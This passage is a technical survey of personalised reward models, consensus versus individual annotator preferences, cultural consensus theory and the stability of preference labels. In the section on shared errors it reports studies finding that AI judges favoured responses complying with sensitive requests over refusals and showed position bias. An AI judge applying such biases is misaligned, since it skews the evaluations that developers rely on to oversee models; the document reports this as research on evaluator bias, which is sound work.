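A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn using the earlier tokens. By the last layer, the list for a response's final token depends on the whole prompt and response, so it can represent both. This list is the response's embedding, e(i). According to Liu and colleagues, it has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3.

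A standard reward model multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is called a reward direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 1) for response A and (1, 2) for response B. The direction (1, 0.5) scores A at 3.5 and B at 2, a gap of 1.5 in favour of A. The direction (−0.5, 1) scores A at −0.5 and B at 1.5, a gap of 2 in favour of B.

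Many methods keep the language model's weights frozen and fit only the directions, so each response needs to go through the model only once. Eldagla and colleagues could fit directions for 200 people in about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a separate direction for each of those 200 people would involve 819,200 unknowns. Using eight shared directions and eight weights per person reduces this to 34,368.

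### Shared directions with personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give all users the same few directions b₁ to b_r, and give each user k a set of weights:

u(k, i) = w(k, 1) × [b₁ · e(i)] + … + w(k, r) × [b_r · e(i)].

The dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add them up". This is a low-rank model in which the text determines each response's position on each dimension. No weight can be negative, and each user's weights sum to 1. With the two directions from the example, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers A by 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 and chooses it 69% of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers B by 1.3.

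LoRe fits the directions and the weights together by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the users' choices. Each user counts equally in the total, however many labels they gave. Bose and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the number of directions, from 2 to 50. For a new user, LoRe keeps the directions fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer labels than fitting a whole direction.

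LoRe has no separate term for the consensus. If everyone likes accurate answers and some people also like long ones, a user's weights reflect both facts at once.

### Splitting the weights

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, writes each weight as a population weight plus a personal deviation. Combining the shared directions with the population weights gives one direction C for everybody, and combining them with user k's deviations gives a personal direction D(k). The score becomes

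u(k, i) = C · e(i) + D(k) · e(i),

which is the basic equation with both c(i) and d(k, i) computed from the text. Setting every D(k) to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population.

RBD fits these directions by minimising

loss = −[average over all pairs of log P(chosen over rejected)] + λ₁ × |C|² + λ₂ × [average over users of |D(k)|²],

where |C|² is the sum of the squared numbers in C. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The others penalise long directions, with separate strengths λ₁ and λ₂, so an analyst can restrict the personal part without restricting the consensus. The penalty on D(k) is a form of shrinkage, and it has half as much effect on a user who gave twice as many pairs. (Because the first term averages over pairs, busy users also have more influence on C than they would in LoRe.)

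The penalties also determine what counts as consensus. If every user likes accuracy, the model could represent that preference in C or in every D(k) and make the same predictions. At the minimum of the loss, the average of the personal directions equals λ₁ / λ₂ times C. Eldagla and colleagues used validation data to select λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 10, so the average is a thousandth of C. In practice, this is almost the same as HJA's constraint that departures balance to zero.

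### Signed weights and the meaning of a direction

RBD allows negative weights. Suppose the only shared direction runs from short answers to long ones. RBD can give a weight of 1 to someone who likes long answers and −1 to someone who likes short ones. LoRe's weights for each person must sum to 1, so with one direction it has to give both people a weight of 1, which makes it a pooled model. It needs a second direction, pointing the opposite way, to represent their disagreement.

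Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one direction, RBD predicted 89.0% of held-out choices and LoRe predicted 50.9%. LoRe reached 88.8% with two directions.

Because the weights are signed, a single shared direction has no meaning on its own. For example, if one direction represents length and another represents formality, a user who wants long answers and doesn't care about formality could have weights of 2 and 0. Replacing the two directions with their sum and difference, and the weights with 1 and 1, leaves the user's overall direction at twice the length direction, because the formality parts cancel. Every prediction stays the same, and so do both penalties, because they depend only on C and D(k). But an analyst who inspected the new directions would find "long and formal" and "long and informal", and might conclude that formality mattered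 to this user.

An analyst should therefore interpret C and the users' full directions, which don't change when the shared directions do. To describe how users differ, Eldagla and colleagues suggest finding the main axes of variation among the personal directions.

### What the personal terms add

For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 annotators who had worked in English and had at least 50 usable pairs. The median annotator had 225 pairs, but probably made closer to 75 separate decisions, because choosing the best of four responses produces up to three pairs. The researchers took embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter version of the Skywork reward model and used that model's own scores as the baseline. They held out whole conversation turns so that pairs from one decision never appeared in both training and test data.

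| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's own scores | – | 64.0% |
| LoRe | 99.5% | 61% |
| RBD | 72.5% | 67% |

RBD beat the baseline by 3.0 points, while LoRe nearly memorised its training pairs and scored 3.2 points below the baseline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRe because Eldagla and colleagues turned off an optional penalty in its released code that pulls the shared directions towards the base model's direction. They described leaving it off as the setting most favourable to LoRe. With a penalty strong enough to reproduce the base model, LoRe would have scored 64.0% on these data.

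The 3-point gain came entirely from the consensus. When Eldagla and colleagues set every personal direction to zero, RBD's accuracy changed by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On a test set of 9,010 pairs, 0.07 points is about 6 pairs. (The margin describes variation between model sizes and training runs, so it doesn't include the chance involved in picking these 200 people.)

The penalty does not seem to have suppressed the personal terms, since neither removing it nor raising it to 16 made a difference. A shortage of labels per person also seems an unlikely explanation, because there was no gain even for the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

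PRISM has 1,029 people and roughly a tenth as much data per person. On this dataset, the consensus direction predicted 63.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 59.0% for the base model. A user's own direction predicted that user's held-out pairs no better than another user's direction did.

The consensus was reproducible within the Community Alignment dataset. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 of its annotators into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, almost as high as the 67.2% from that half's own direction. The consensus did not carry over between datasets, though. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of the Community Alignment pairs, fewer than the base model did. Like a beholder index, a consensus direction is specific to the judges and items it was estimated from.

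### Testing the method on planted preferences

A result of zero could mean that there were no individual preferences or that RBD can't find them. Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data they knew contained such preferences.

The researchers created 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. A language model wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, and each user judged about 240 pairs from this shared pool. A single direction for everybody predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than that of another user chosen at random. RBD therefore works with about as many pairs per person as it had on Community Alignment, at least when tastes are strong. The simulated users never made mistakes, because each choice followed directly from the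 user's tastes and the researchers had removed near-ties.

In the other test, they planted a preference in PRISM. They took the differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses and removed the component along one direction. They then added a fixed amount along that direction for half the people and subtracted it for the other half. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the added signal to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough data to find some individual preferences.

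But the planted preference was very large. Even the weakest planted signal was half as long as a typical difference between two responses. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of their length, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger. Real differences are not spread evenly, so the true ratio is probably smaller. It would be useful to know the weakest signal that RBD can detect, but no strengths between zero and this one were tested.

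### What the missing gain rules out

In the running example from the face-rating methods, individual taste made up 43% of the stable variance. Someone who knew the consensus exactly would correctly predict 73% of a judge's choices, and someone who also knew that judge's stable tastes would predict 84%. A method that captured only a tenth of the variance in individual taste would still gain about 1 point over the consensus alone. RBD's change of −0.07 points suggests that it captured almost none of this variance, if tastes in Community Alignment are even roughly as strong.

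The annotators may still have had such tastes. RBD gives each person one direction for all prompts, which doesn't fit well with someone who wants religious comfort after a bereavement but has no use for religion in a recipe. The embeddings may also lack the relevant information, because Skywork was trained to score responses for people in general, and that training didn't require it to preserve differences that matter to only some of them. A linear direction can't recover a distinction that the embedding has lost. Eldagla and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover with this representation and these data.

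Asking the annotators some questions again would show whether they had stable tastes for RBD to find.

### A formatting fault in an earlier positive result

Bose and colleagues had reported a large gain from personal weights on PRISM. Their method, LoRe, predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model on the same embeddings. Its accuracy was the same for new people as for those used in training, although people had supplied fewer than four examples each on average.

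Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code and found that it stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a reward model could identify them by their punctuation without learning anything about preference. The test data had the same fault, so held-out accuracy was about 98%. After the correction it was about 59%, no better than the base model. Eldagla and colleagues don't name the dataset for these figures, but the base model scores 59% on PRISM.

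They also report that Bose and colleagues, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy with the published accuracies to this preprocessing. This second-hand account doesn't establish how much each published number would change. The published 71.0% is far below 98%, so the original experiments may not have had the fault in the same form. Until someone reruns them, the PRISM result is not good evidence for personal weights. Later work that reuses the released preprocessing could have the same problem.

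### Where personal terms do help

Other results in favour of personal terms don't depend on PRISM. Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from 40 annotators who had each labelled about 4,000 pairs. They trained on 100 or 150 pairs from each of 20 annotators and found gains of 5.6 and 2.8 points over the pooled model. On PersonalLLM, whose simulated users score responses with a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, the gain was 7.4 points when users differed most and 2.8 when they differed least.

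The table compares these results with RBD's and with those of crowdGPPL.

| Method and data | People in training | Labels per person | Shared items | Gain from personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBD, Community Alignment | 200 | 225 pairs (median) | Some | None |
| RBD, PRISM | 1,029 | About a tenth as many | Almost none | None |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 | 100 or 150 pairs | Probably few | 5.6 or 2.8 points |
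| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 45 pairs | About 5 users per prompt | 2.8 to 7.4 points |
| crowdGPPL, sushi | 100 | 20 pairs | All 10 items | 19 points |
| crowdGPPL, arguments | Up to 1,442 | About 11 pairs | About 31 comparisons per argument | 1 point |

The pattern seems to depend more on the kind of item than on the amount of data per person, which doesn't explain it, since the Community Alignment users gave more labels than the sushi eaters. The sushi comparisons reuse the same ten kinds, so what a person reveals in one comparison applies directly to the next. Chatbot responses are nearly always new, so knowing a person's taste helps only if the embedding carries it from one conversation to another. PersonalLLM is the easiest case for LoRe, because its simulated users follow LoRe's own equation, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

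The baselines also differ. RBD's comparison removes the personal terms from a fitted model and keeps everything else the same. LoRe and crowdGPPL were compared with separately trained pooled models, which can do worse for reasons other than ignoring personal preference. On the Reddit summaries, the pooled model fitted 4,096 numbers to 2,000 pairs, few enough to memorise. When the training set grew to 3,000 pairs, the pooled model improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9, so at least part of LoRe's lead may have arisen because the pooled model had too little data. Giving every annotator LoRe's average weights and measuring the loss in accuracy would show how much of the lead came from personal preference.

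Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, claim further gains on the three datasets Bose and colleagues used. Their method, VRF, beat a pooled model, LoRe and three other personalised methods for both known and new users. It also retrains the whole language model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, so the embeddings can adapt to differences between people. Retraining might overcome one of RBD's limitations, but the baselines again don't include the same model without its personal weights.

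A benchmark built around individual users still needs that comparison, because a model can predict one person's choices accurately from the consensus alone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models choose the response that meets a particular user's criteria. No model exceeded 76% accuracy in any domain. Models that knew nothing about the user still beat chance, apparently because personal criteria partly overlap with what people want in general.

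PEBS fits this picture as well, since its gain on PRISM came mainly from each person's offset, which has no effect on comparisons.

### Adapting to a new user from a few choices

A commercial chatbot constantly gets new users whose preferences are unknown. To simulate this, Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 140 Community Alignment users, then held the shared directions and population weights fixed and estimated personal deviations for the other 60 users.

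| Pairs from each new user | Consensus only | With personal term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The base model scored 63.8% for these users, so the consensus helped people who had played no part in estimating it. Adding personal terms lowered the score in all four cases, though by about as much as scores varied between the three runs.

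Proper shrinkage should prevent most of this harm by keeping the personal term near zero when there are only 5 pairs. Part of the cause may be that RBD's loss averages the fit over the available pairs. For a single new user, the penalty therefore has the same weight relative to the data with 5 pairs as with 50. Under ordinary shrinkage, its relative weight would be ten times as large with 5 pairs as with 50.

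VRF, from Lee and colleagues, uses each of a user's choices to estimate the user's position in a space of preferences, with a variance that measures the uncertainty of each estimate. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with a lower variance. For example, an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1 and an estimate of 3 with a variance of 4 combine to 1.4, with a variance of 0.8. The user's weight on each shared direction depends on how close the combined estimate is to that direction's reference point, which comes from the whole population. The network that produces the estimates is already trained, so a new user requires no further fitting.

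VRF also makes a less confident prediction when the shared directions disagree about a pair. Suppose two directions have equal weight, and one favours A by 3 while the other favours B by 1. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing A, but VRF lowers this to 65%.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that some methods of this kind would stay wrong even with unlimited choices from the new user. They study a single-layer transformer, a simplified version of the type of network behind language models. It takes a new user's choices as examples, computes a kind of average of them, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix learned from earlier users.

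Choices level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose every pair differs by one unit of a single quality, and a user prefers more of it by θ. The average given to the network is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.91 when θ is 3. A multiplier of 2.16 is right for the first user, but it gives the second a preference of 1.96 instead of 3. The predicted chance that the second user chooses the better response is then 88%, but the true chance is 95%. More examples would make the average more precise but would not remove this error.

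Sun and colleagues prove only that this simple network cannot adapt from comparisons alone, though they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. An ordinary logistic regression on the same choices would recover θ. They propose also recording how long people take to decide, since quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences. Decision times could help any method when labels are scarce.

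### Dimensions of preference without people

Most preference datasets don't record who gave each label, so nobody can fit LoRe or RBD to them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for dimensions of preference in such pooled data. Their decomposed reward models (DRMs) use these steps:

1. Subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, for each of 550,000 pairs.
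2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
3. Treat each direction as a separate reward model, and keep the first 100.
4. Given a few labels that reflect a new preference, weight each direction by exp(−loss), where the loss measures how badly it predicts those labels.

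Some of the directions match recognisable qualities. With a reward model of 2 billion parameters, the tenth direction scored the funnier response higher in 96% of test pairs, compared with 69% for a single reward direction trained on all the data. Luo and colleagues used the test results to choose the best of 100 directions, which favours directions that scored well by chance. But with about 80 pairs per quality, the best of 100 random directions would score only about 64%, so chance can't explain the 96%.

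Given five examples of each of five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, DRMs averaged 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the single direction. But 100 random directions with the same weighting scheme reached 84.8%, so most of the gain with this model came from weighting many directions to fit the examples, and less than a third came from PCA. With a larger reward model, DRMs scored 93.1%, the single direction 84.4%, and the better of two sets of random directions 87.5%.

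PCA hardly uses the preference labels. If an annotator had preferred the other response, the difference between the embeddings would change sign but still lie along the same line and contribute the same variation. The labels affect PCA only through the average difference, where the consensus would appear, and the method subtracts that average first. Eldagla and colleagues found that in PRISM the average difference alone predicts choices as well as the base model does, at 59%. PCA's directions therefore describe how responses differ, including in ways that may not affect anyone's preferences.

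Only the labels in the last step connect the directions to a preference. Luo and colleagues took those labels from benchmark categories in their experiments. Five examples of humour all favour the funnier response, whereas five choices by one person would reflect several tastes and some noise. Their results show that a few consistent examples can pick out a quality, but leave open whether people differ along these dimensions and whether five choices would be enough to place a person on them.

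## What the consensus and the individual part say about preference

Suppose ten judges all prefer response A to response B. A may be correct and B wrong. Both may be correct, and the judges may share a taste for A's layout. Or A may be wrong but written in a confident tone that persuades all ten. The labels are the same in all three cases, so agreement alone cannot show whether the consensus component c(i) reflects quality, taste or bias, however precisely an analyst estimates it.

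The individual component d(k, i) is just as hard to interpret. A judge who repeatedly disagrees with the panel may have different values, know more about the subject, or have misread the instructions. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that the fitted model doesn't contain.

### When agreement shows knowledge

Anthropologists often interview people about a subject, such as plants or diseases, without knowing the right answers themselves. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement among the people interviewed. Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that people who know a subject agree about it, while people who guess do not. The University of Manchester's teaching page *Cultural Consensus Analysis* compares the method to recovering a test's lost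 answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

Each question has L possible answers, one of them correct. A judge with competence D knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses, so

P(correct) = D + (1 − D) / L.

With a competence of 0.7 and five options, a judge is right 0.7 + 0.3 / 5 = 76% of the time. How often two judges agree then determines the product of their competences:

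(L × agreement − 1) / (L − 1) = D(1) × D(2).

With two options, D equals the quantity e from the Dawid–Skene example, and the calculation is the same.

Each judge's competence then determines how much weight their answers get. On a yes-or-no question, a judge with a competence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time. If four such judges agree, the odds that they are right are (0.85 / 0.15)⁴, or about 1,000 to 1. This helps explain why Romney and colleagues reported good results from as few as four people in familiar subjects.

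The method assumes that one answer key applies to all the judges, and that they answer independently, so only the key makes them agree beyond chance. It also assumes that a judge has the same competence on every question. Romney and colleagues call this assumption strong but found the analysis robust to violations of it in practice.

The anthropologist James Boster led people through gardens in the Amazon and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. The people who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he asked again, which is good evidence that they weren't guessing. A shared answer can hardly be wrong here, since the correct name for a plant is the name that people use. Cultural consensus theory counts as correct whatever the culture treats as correct, but on a question about a date or a bug in a program, everyone can agree and be mistaken.

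### Testing for a single answer key

To test from the data whether one key is enough, the analyst makes a table with a row and a column for every judge, where each cell is the product of the row judge's and the column judge's competences. If all the judges follow one key, a single pattern explains the table. The table's eigenvalues measure the strength of its patterns, and a common rule of thumb accepts a single key when the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the second. Also, no judge should have a clearly negative competence. Romney and colleagues say that the model does not apply when judges' answers are truly negatively correlated.

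The table below gives the expected eigenvalues for ten judges who each have a competence of 0.7 on yes-or-no questions.

| Panel | Largest | Second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 4.90 | 0 | – |
| Two groups of five, keys agree on half the questions | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1 |
| Two groups of five, keys agree on three quarters | 3.68 | 1.23 | 3 |
| Groups of eight and two, keys agree on half the questions | 3.92 | 0.98 | 4 |

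The test easily detects an even split between two unrelated keys. But it misses the split in a panel whose halves give opposite answers to a quarter of the questions, and in the panel of eight and two. In the latter, the model estimates the competence of the two people in the minority as zero, although they know their own key as well as the others know theirs.

The test cannot detect mistakes that all the judges share. Suppose the ten judges all believe the same wrong answer on 5% of the questions and are otherwise as before. Each is now right 81% of the time, but the model estimates their accuracy at 86%, because the shared mistakes increase agreement and enter the recovered key as correct answers. When four of the judges give the same answer, that answer is wrong about 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. Adding more judges with the same wrong beliefs cannot bring the panel's error rate below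 5%.

### Errors and leanings that judges share

A shared error is easiest to see when someone knows the right answer, as with the two faces that the common ranking put in the wrong age order.

Evidence suggests that AI judges have leanings that a panel of them could easily share. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024) gave an AI judge pairs of responses on which human annotators had disagreed. The judge named a winner in 73.8% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref, about as often as for pairs on which the annotators agreed (73.1%). When one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When a prompt was unclear, responses that covered several possible meanings scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while those that asked the user to clarify scored 6.94.

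The researchers then examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that their own model rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some language models had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance every time. If all the AI judges on a panel shared this preference, they would show a strong consensus on questions that divide people. The study didn't test how many different AI judges share it, and the judges of 2024 are now old, so a developer would have to check a current panel.

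Awuni and colleagues found position bias in their AI judges, and this bias can also create agreement. Two judges who always pick the first response agree perfectly, and if the order of the responses never changes, their habit looks like a judgment of quality.

An analyst can look for a shared bias by changing one property of a response and keeping the rest. For example, the analyst could add a paragraph that repeats what the response has already said, then ask the same panel to compare the two versions. If the judges prefer the padded version, their consensus includes a preference for length. The labels don't show whether this preference is a bias or a taste, because they don't record whether the judges would still want the longer version after noticing that it says nothing new.

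### How the consensus depends on the panel

Even a consensus free of errors depends on who is on the panel. Suppose religious judges prefer a consoling reply that mentions faith to a secular one by 2, and all other judges prefer the secular reply by 1. In the table, positive numbers indicate a preference for the reply that mentions faith.

| Religious share of the panel | Consensus gap | Departure of a religious judge | Departure of any other judge |
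|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.8 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| 40% | +0.2 | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| 20% | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.6 |

The consensus changes sign as the share of religious judges on the panel changes, even though no judge has changed their mind. Each judge's departure changes too, because it is measured from the panel average. A religious judge is twice as far from the average on the last panel as on the first. An analyst who knows which judges are religious can recompute the consensus for any mix of judges. Without that information, the consensus applies only to populations that resemble the panel.

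Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, changed the consensus in a real dataset by leaving out some of the annotators. In the dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers measured how often each annotator gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had scored prompts 13 points higher on average.

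The researchers conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments and doesn't average out. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could come from the scale, though, because an annotator who gives every prompt 100 is both as severe as possible and perfectly consistent. And if lenient annotators really do find fewer things harmful, the filter removed their opinions as well as noise.

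### Where individual departures come from

Judges may depart from the consensus because they hold different values, prefer a different style, read an unclear prompt differently, or know more or less about the subject than the others, as a coding expert among generalists does. A judge may also have made a mistake, or may have had no opinion before being asked and made one up on the spot.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to identify ten causes of disagreement, such as length and errors. They grouped these causes into four classes.

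| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
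| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database. One response described itself as a server, and the other started printing database output.

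The list has no category for answers made up on the spot, and the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader who looks for such a cause will usually find one. Applying the same categories to pairs on which everyone agreed would show how much more common each cause is when people disagree. Three of the researchers also labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset separately, and their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58. (Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.)

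Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than chance at detecting disputed pairs because they were about as confident on those pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained on the majority's choices gave their preferred response an average probability of 79.8% on disputed pairs and 78.6% on agreed ones. Training on every annotator's label lowered these figures to 66.3% and 66.9%. On HelpSteer2, models trained on every label averaged 67.8% on disputed pairs and 71.8% on agreed ones. If these models had learned the vote shares, they would have been much less confident on disputed pairs.

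Clearer instructions would remove some disagreements and leave others. Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav found examples of both in 2,209 sentences from news articles (*A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, 2022). Annotators marked whether each sentence contained a complication, a resolution or a success, which are the parts of a simple plot. One sentence only mentioned the hacking of the Democratic National Committee's computers, and one annotator counted this as a complication while another did not. A rule for events that are mentioned but not described would settle that case. In another sentence, a company's rebranding included targeting the luxury market. One annotator thought this resolved a problem, and the other saw no plot. No general rule would settle that disagreement, because the annotators understood the word "rebranding" differently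 here.

Levi and colleagues also divided the task into two questions, whether a sentence has any plot and which parts it has. Kappa for the first question was 0.70. After they removed the sentences on which annotators disagreed about it, kappa for the individual parts rose from an average of 0.71 to 0.83. Some rise was inevitable, since every sentence they removed contained a disagreement about at least one part. But the size of the rise suggests that much of the disagreement was about what counts as a plot, so a developer should begin by rewriting the instructions for that decision.

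### How much demographic features explain

If people from the same group departed from the consensus in the same way, a developer could predict a new user's departures from a short questionnaire. Raj tested a version of this idea on PRISM by comparing the slopes and offsets that PEBS fitted for 1,394 participants with their age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency.

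Testing each of six features against each of two fitted numbers makes 12 tests. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after the correction, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in the offsets. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 3 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, while individual offsets have a standard deviation of about 11.

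This is good evidence that these groups cannot replace a separate correction for each person's rating habit, but we can learn little from it about which responses people prefer. Religious people could all prefer the reply that mentions faith and still have the same average offset as everyone else. However, the other evidence in this area is also mostly negative. Knowing people's region, age group and gender did not consistently help predict their taste in sushi, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent annotators were.

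### Do labels express stable preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic objection that researchers have spent years on how to combine preference labels without asking whether each label expresses a preference in the first place. They draw on older research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later showed that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher, and that they make different decisions when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

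The paper sorts labels into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or confusion about it. The remaining labels express genuine preferences.

To distinguish them, the researchers propose checking whether an annotator answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the order of presentation changes, and across different items that involve the same value. None of these checks detects an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". That annotator is consistently answering a different question, which can only be discovered through interviews or by comparing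 how groups respond to particular items.

In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which one person scored nearly identical prompts and responses more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20%. The researchers examined the 44 of these with identical text and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

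A judge with perfectly stable preferences could also produce the scores in these examples. PRISM participants saw up to four responses at once, so a judge who used the slider to compare them might give a plain greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 10 beside three better ones. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers used the content to decide whether anyone could have a real preference about it. The prevalence is uncertain too, because the reported average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases is hard to reconcile with only a fifth of the cases differing by 15 or more.

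PluriHarms provides cleaner evidence about wording. Its annotators had rated three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 71% of these 281 observations the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and at 0 in another. (The paper's headline rate of inconsistency for PluriHarms, 36%, also covers four pairs that the researchers themselves judged to differ in meaning, for which a gap between the scores is reasonable.)

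One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that existing models already treat choices as random, so a person who picks A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference and the label is still useful. They accept this for constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them, or for answers that follow the wording. For comparisons, the worry about non-attitudes seems overstated. Someone with no opinion about A and B has a preference gap of zero and chooses at random. Such choices make the estimated gaps smaller but don't reverse them, as long as the order of the responses varies.

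Wording effects are more serious because annotators usually all see the same wording. If it pushes them all in one direction, that effect becomes part of the consensus, and more data from the same task would not reveal it.

The researchers found that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which they offer as a reply to the objection that inconsistent annotators are just careless. They concede that full consistency checks would be expensive and that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency produces a better reward model. They suggest starting with a small set of repeated items.

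### Checking a departure

Four questions narrow down what a judge's departure means. The table gives the most likely readings of each answer.

| Question | How to find out | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recur on retest? | Ask again after a delay, with the responses in swapped places | A stable taste, belief or misreading | Occasion noise, or an answer made up on the spot |
| Does it carry over to new items? | Predict the judge's choices on pairs not used in fitting | A general taste or habit that a system can use | A taste for particular items, or noise |
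| Does it follow the content? | Change one property, such as length, and keep the rest | A response to what the text says or how it says it | Position bias, a rating habit or carelessness |
| Does it vanish when the instructions are clarified? | Give clearer instructions to a random half of the judges | A different reading of the task | Values, style, expertise or a persistent mistake |

The retest comes first because the answers to the other questions mean little if a judge's departure from the consensus doesn't recur. It needs few labels. The tenth judge from the earlier example, who prefers short answers, repeats a choice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who flips a coin. If each judge answers 20 questions twice, 89% of judges like the tenth will repeat at least 14 of their choices, compared with 6% of coin flippers.

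A rating habit can pass the first two checks. When Raj fitted each PRISM participant's slope and offset to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the error still fell by 7.55%. The habits carried over to new conversations, but that alone doesn't show that participants preferred any particular kind of response.

The check on the instructions needs a comparison group, the random half of judges who don't get the clarification. An analyst will usually investigate departures that look large, and these tend to shrink on a second measurement even if nothing changes in between. In the running example, with an interaction variance of 0.30 and a residual variance of 0.20, a departure of 1 in a single rating has an expected value of 0.6 the next time. Without the comparison group, the analyst would credit the new instructions with that decrease.

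The content of the clarification also matters. Telling annotators that the user wanted the model to act as a database removes disagreement by settling what the prompt meant. An instruction to prefer short answers also removes their disagreement about length, but only because they are now following a rule. When people rated paintings by how much others would like them, their ratings showed less individual taste, though their own taste presumably hadn't changed.

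None of the four checks identifies an expert, because a judge who is confidently wrong can also be stable, consistent across items and unaffected by clearer instructions.

### Three roles for an annotator

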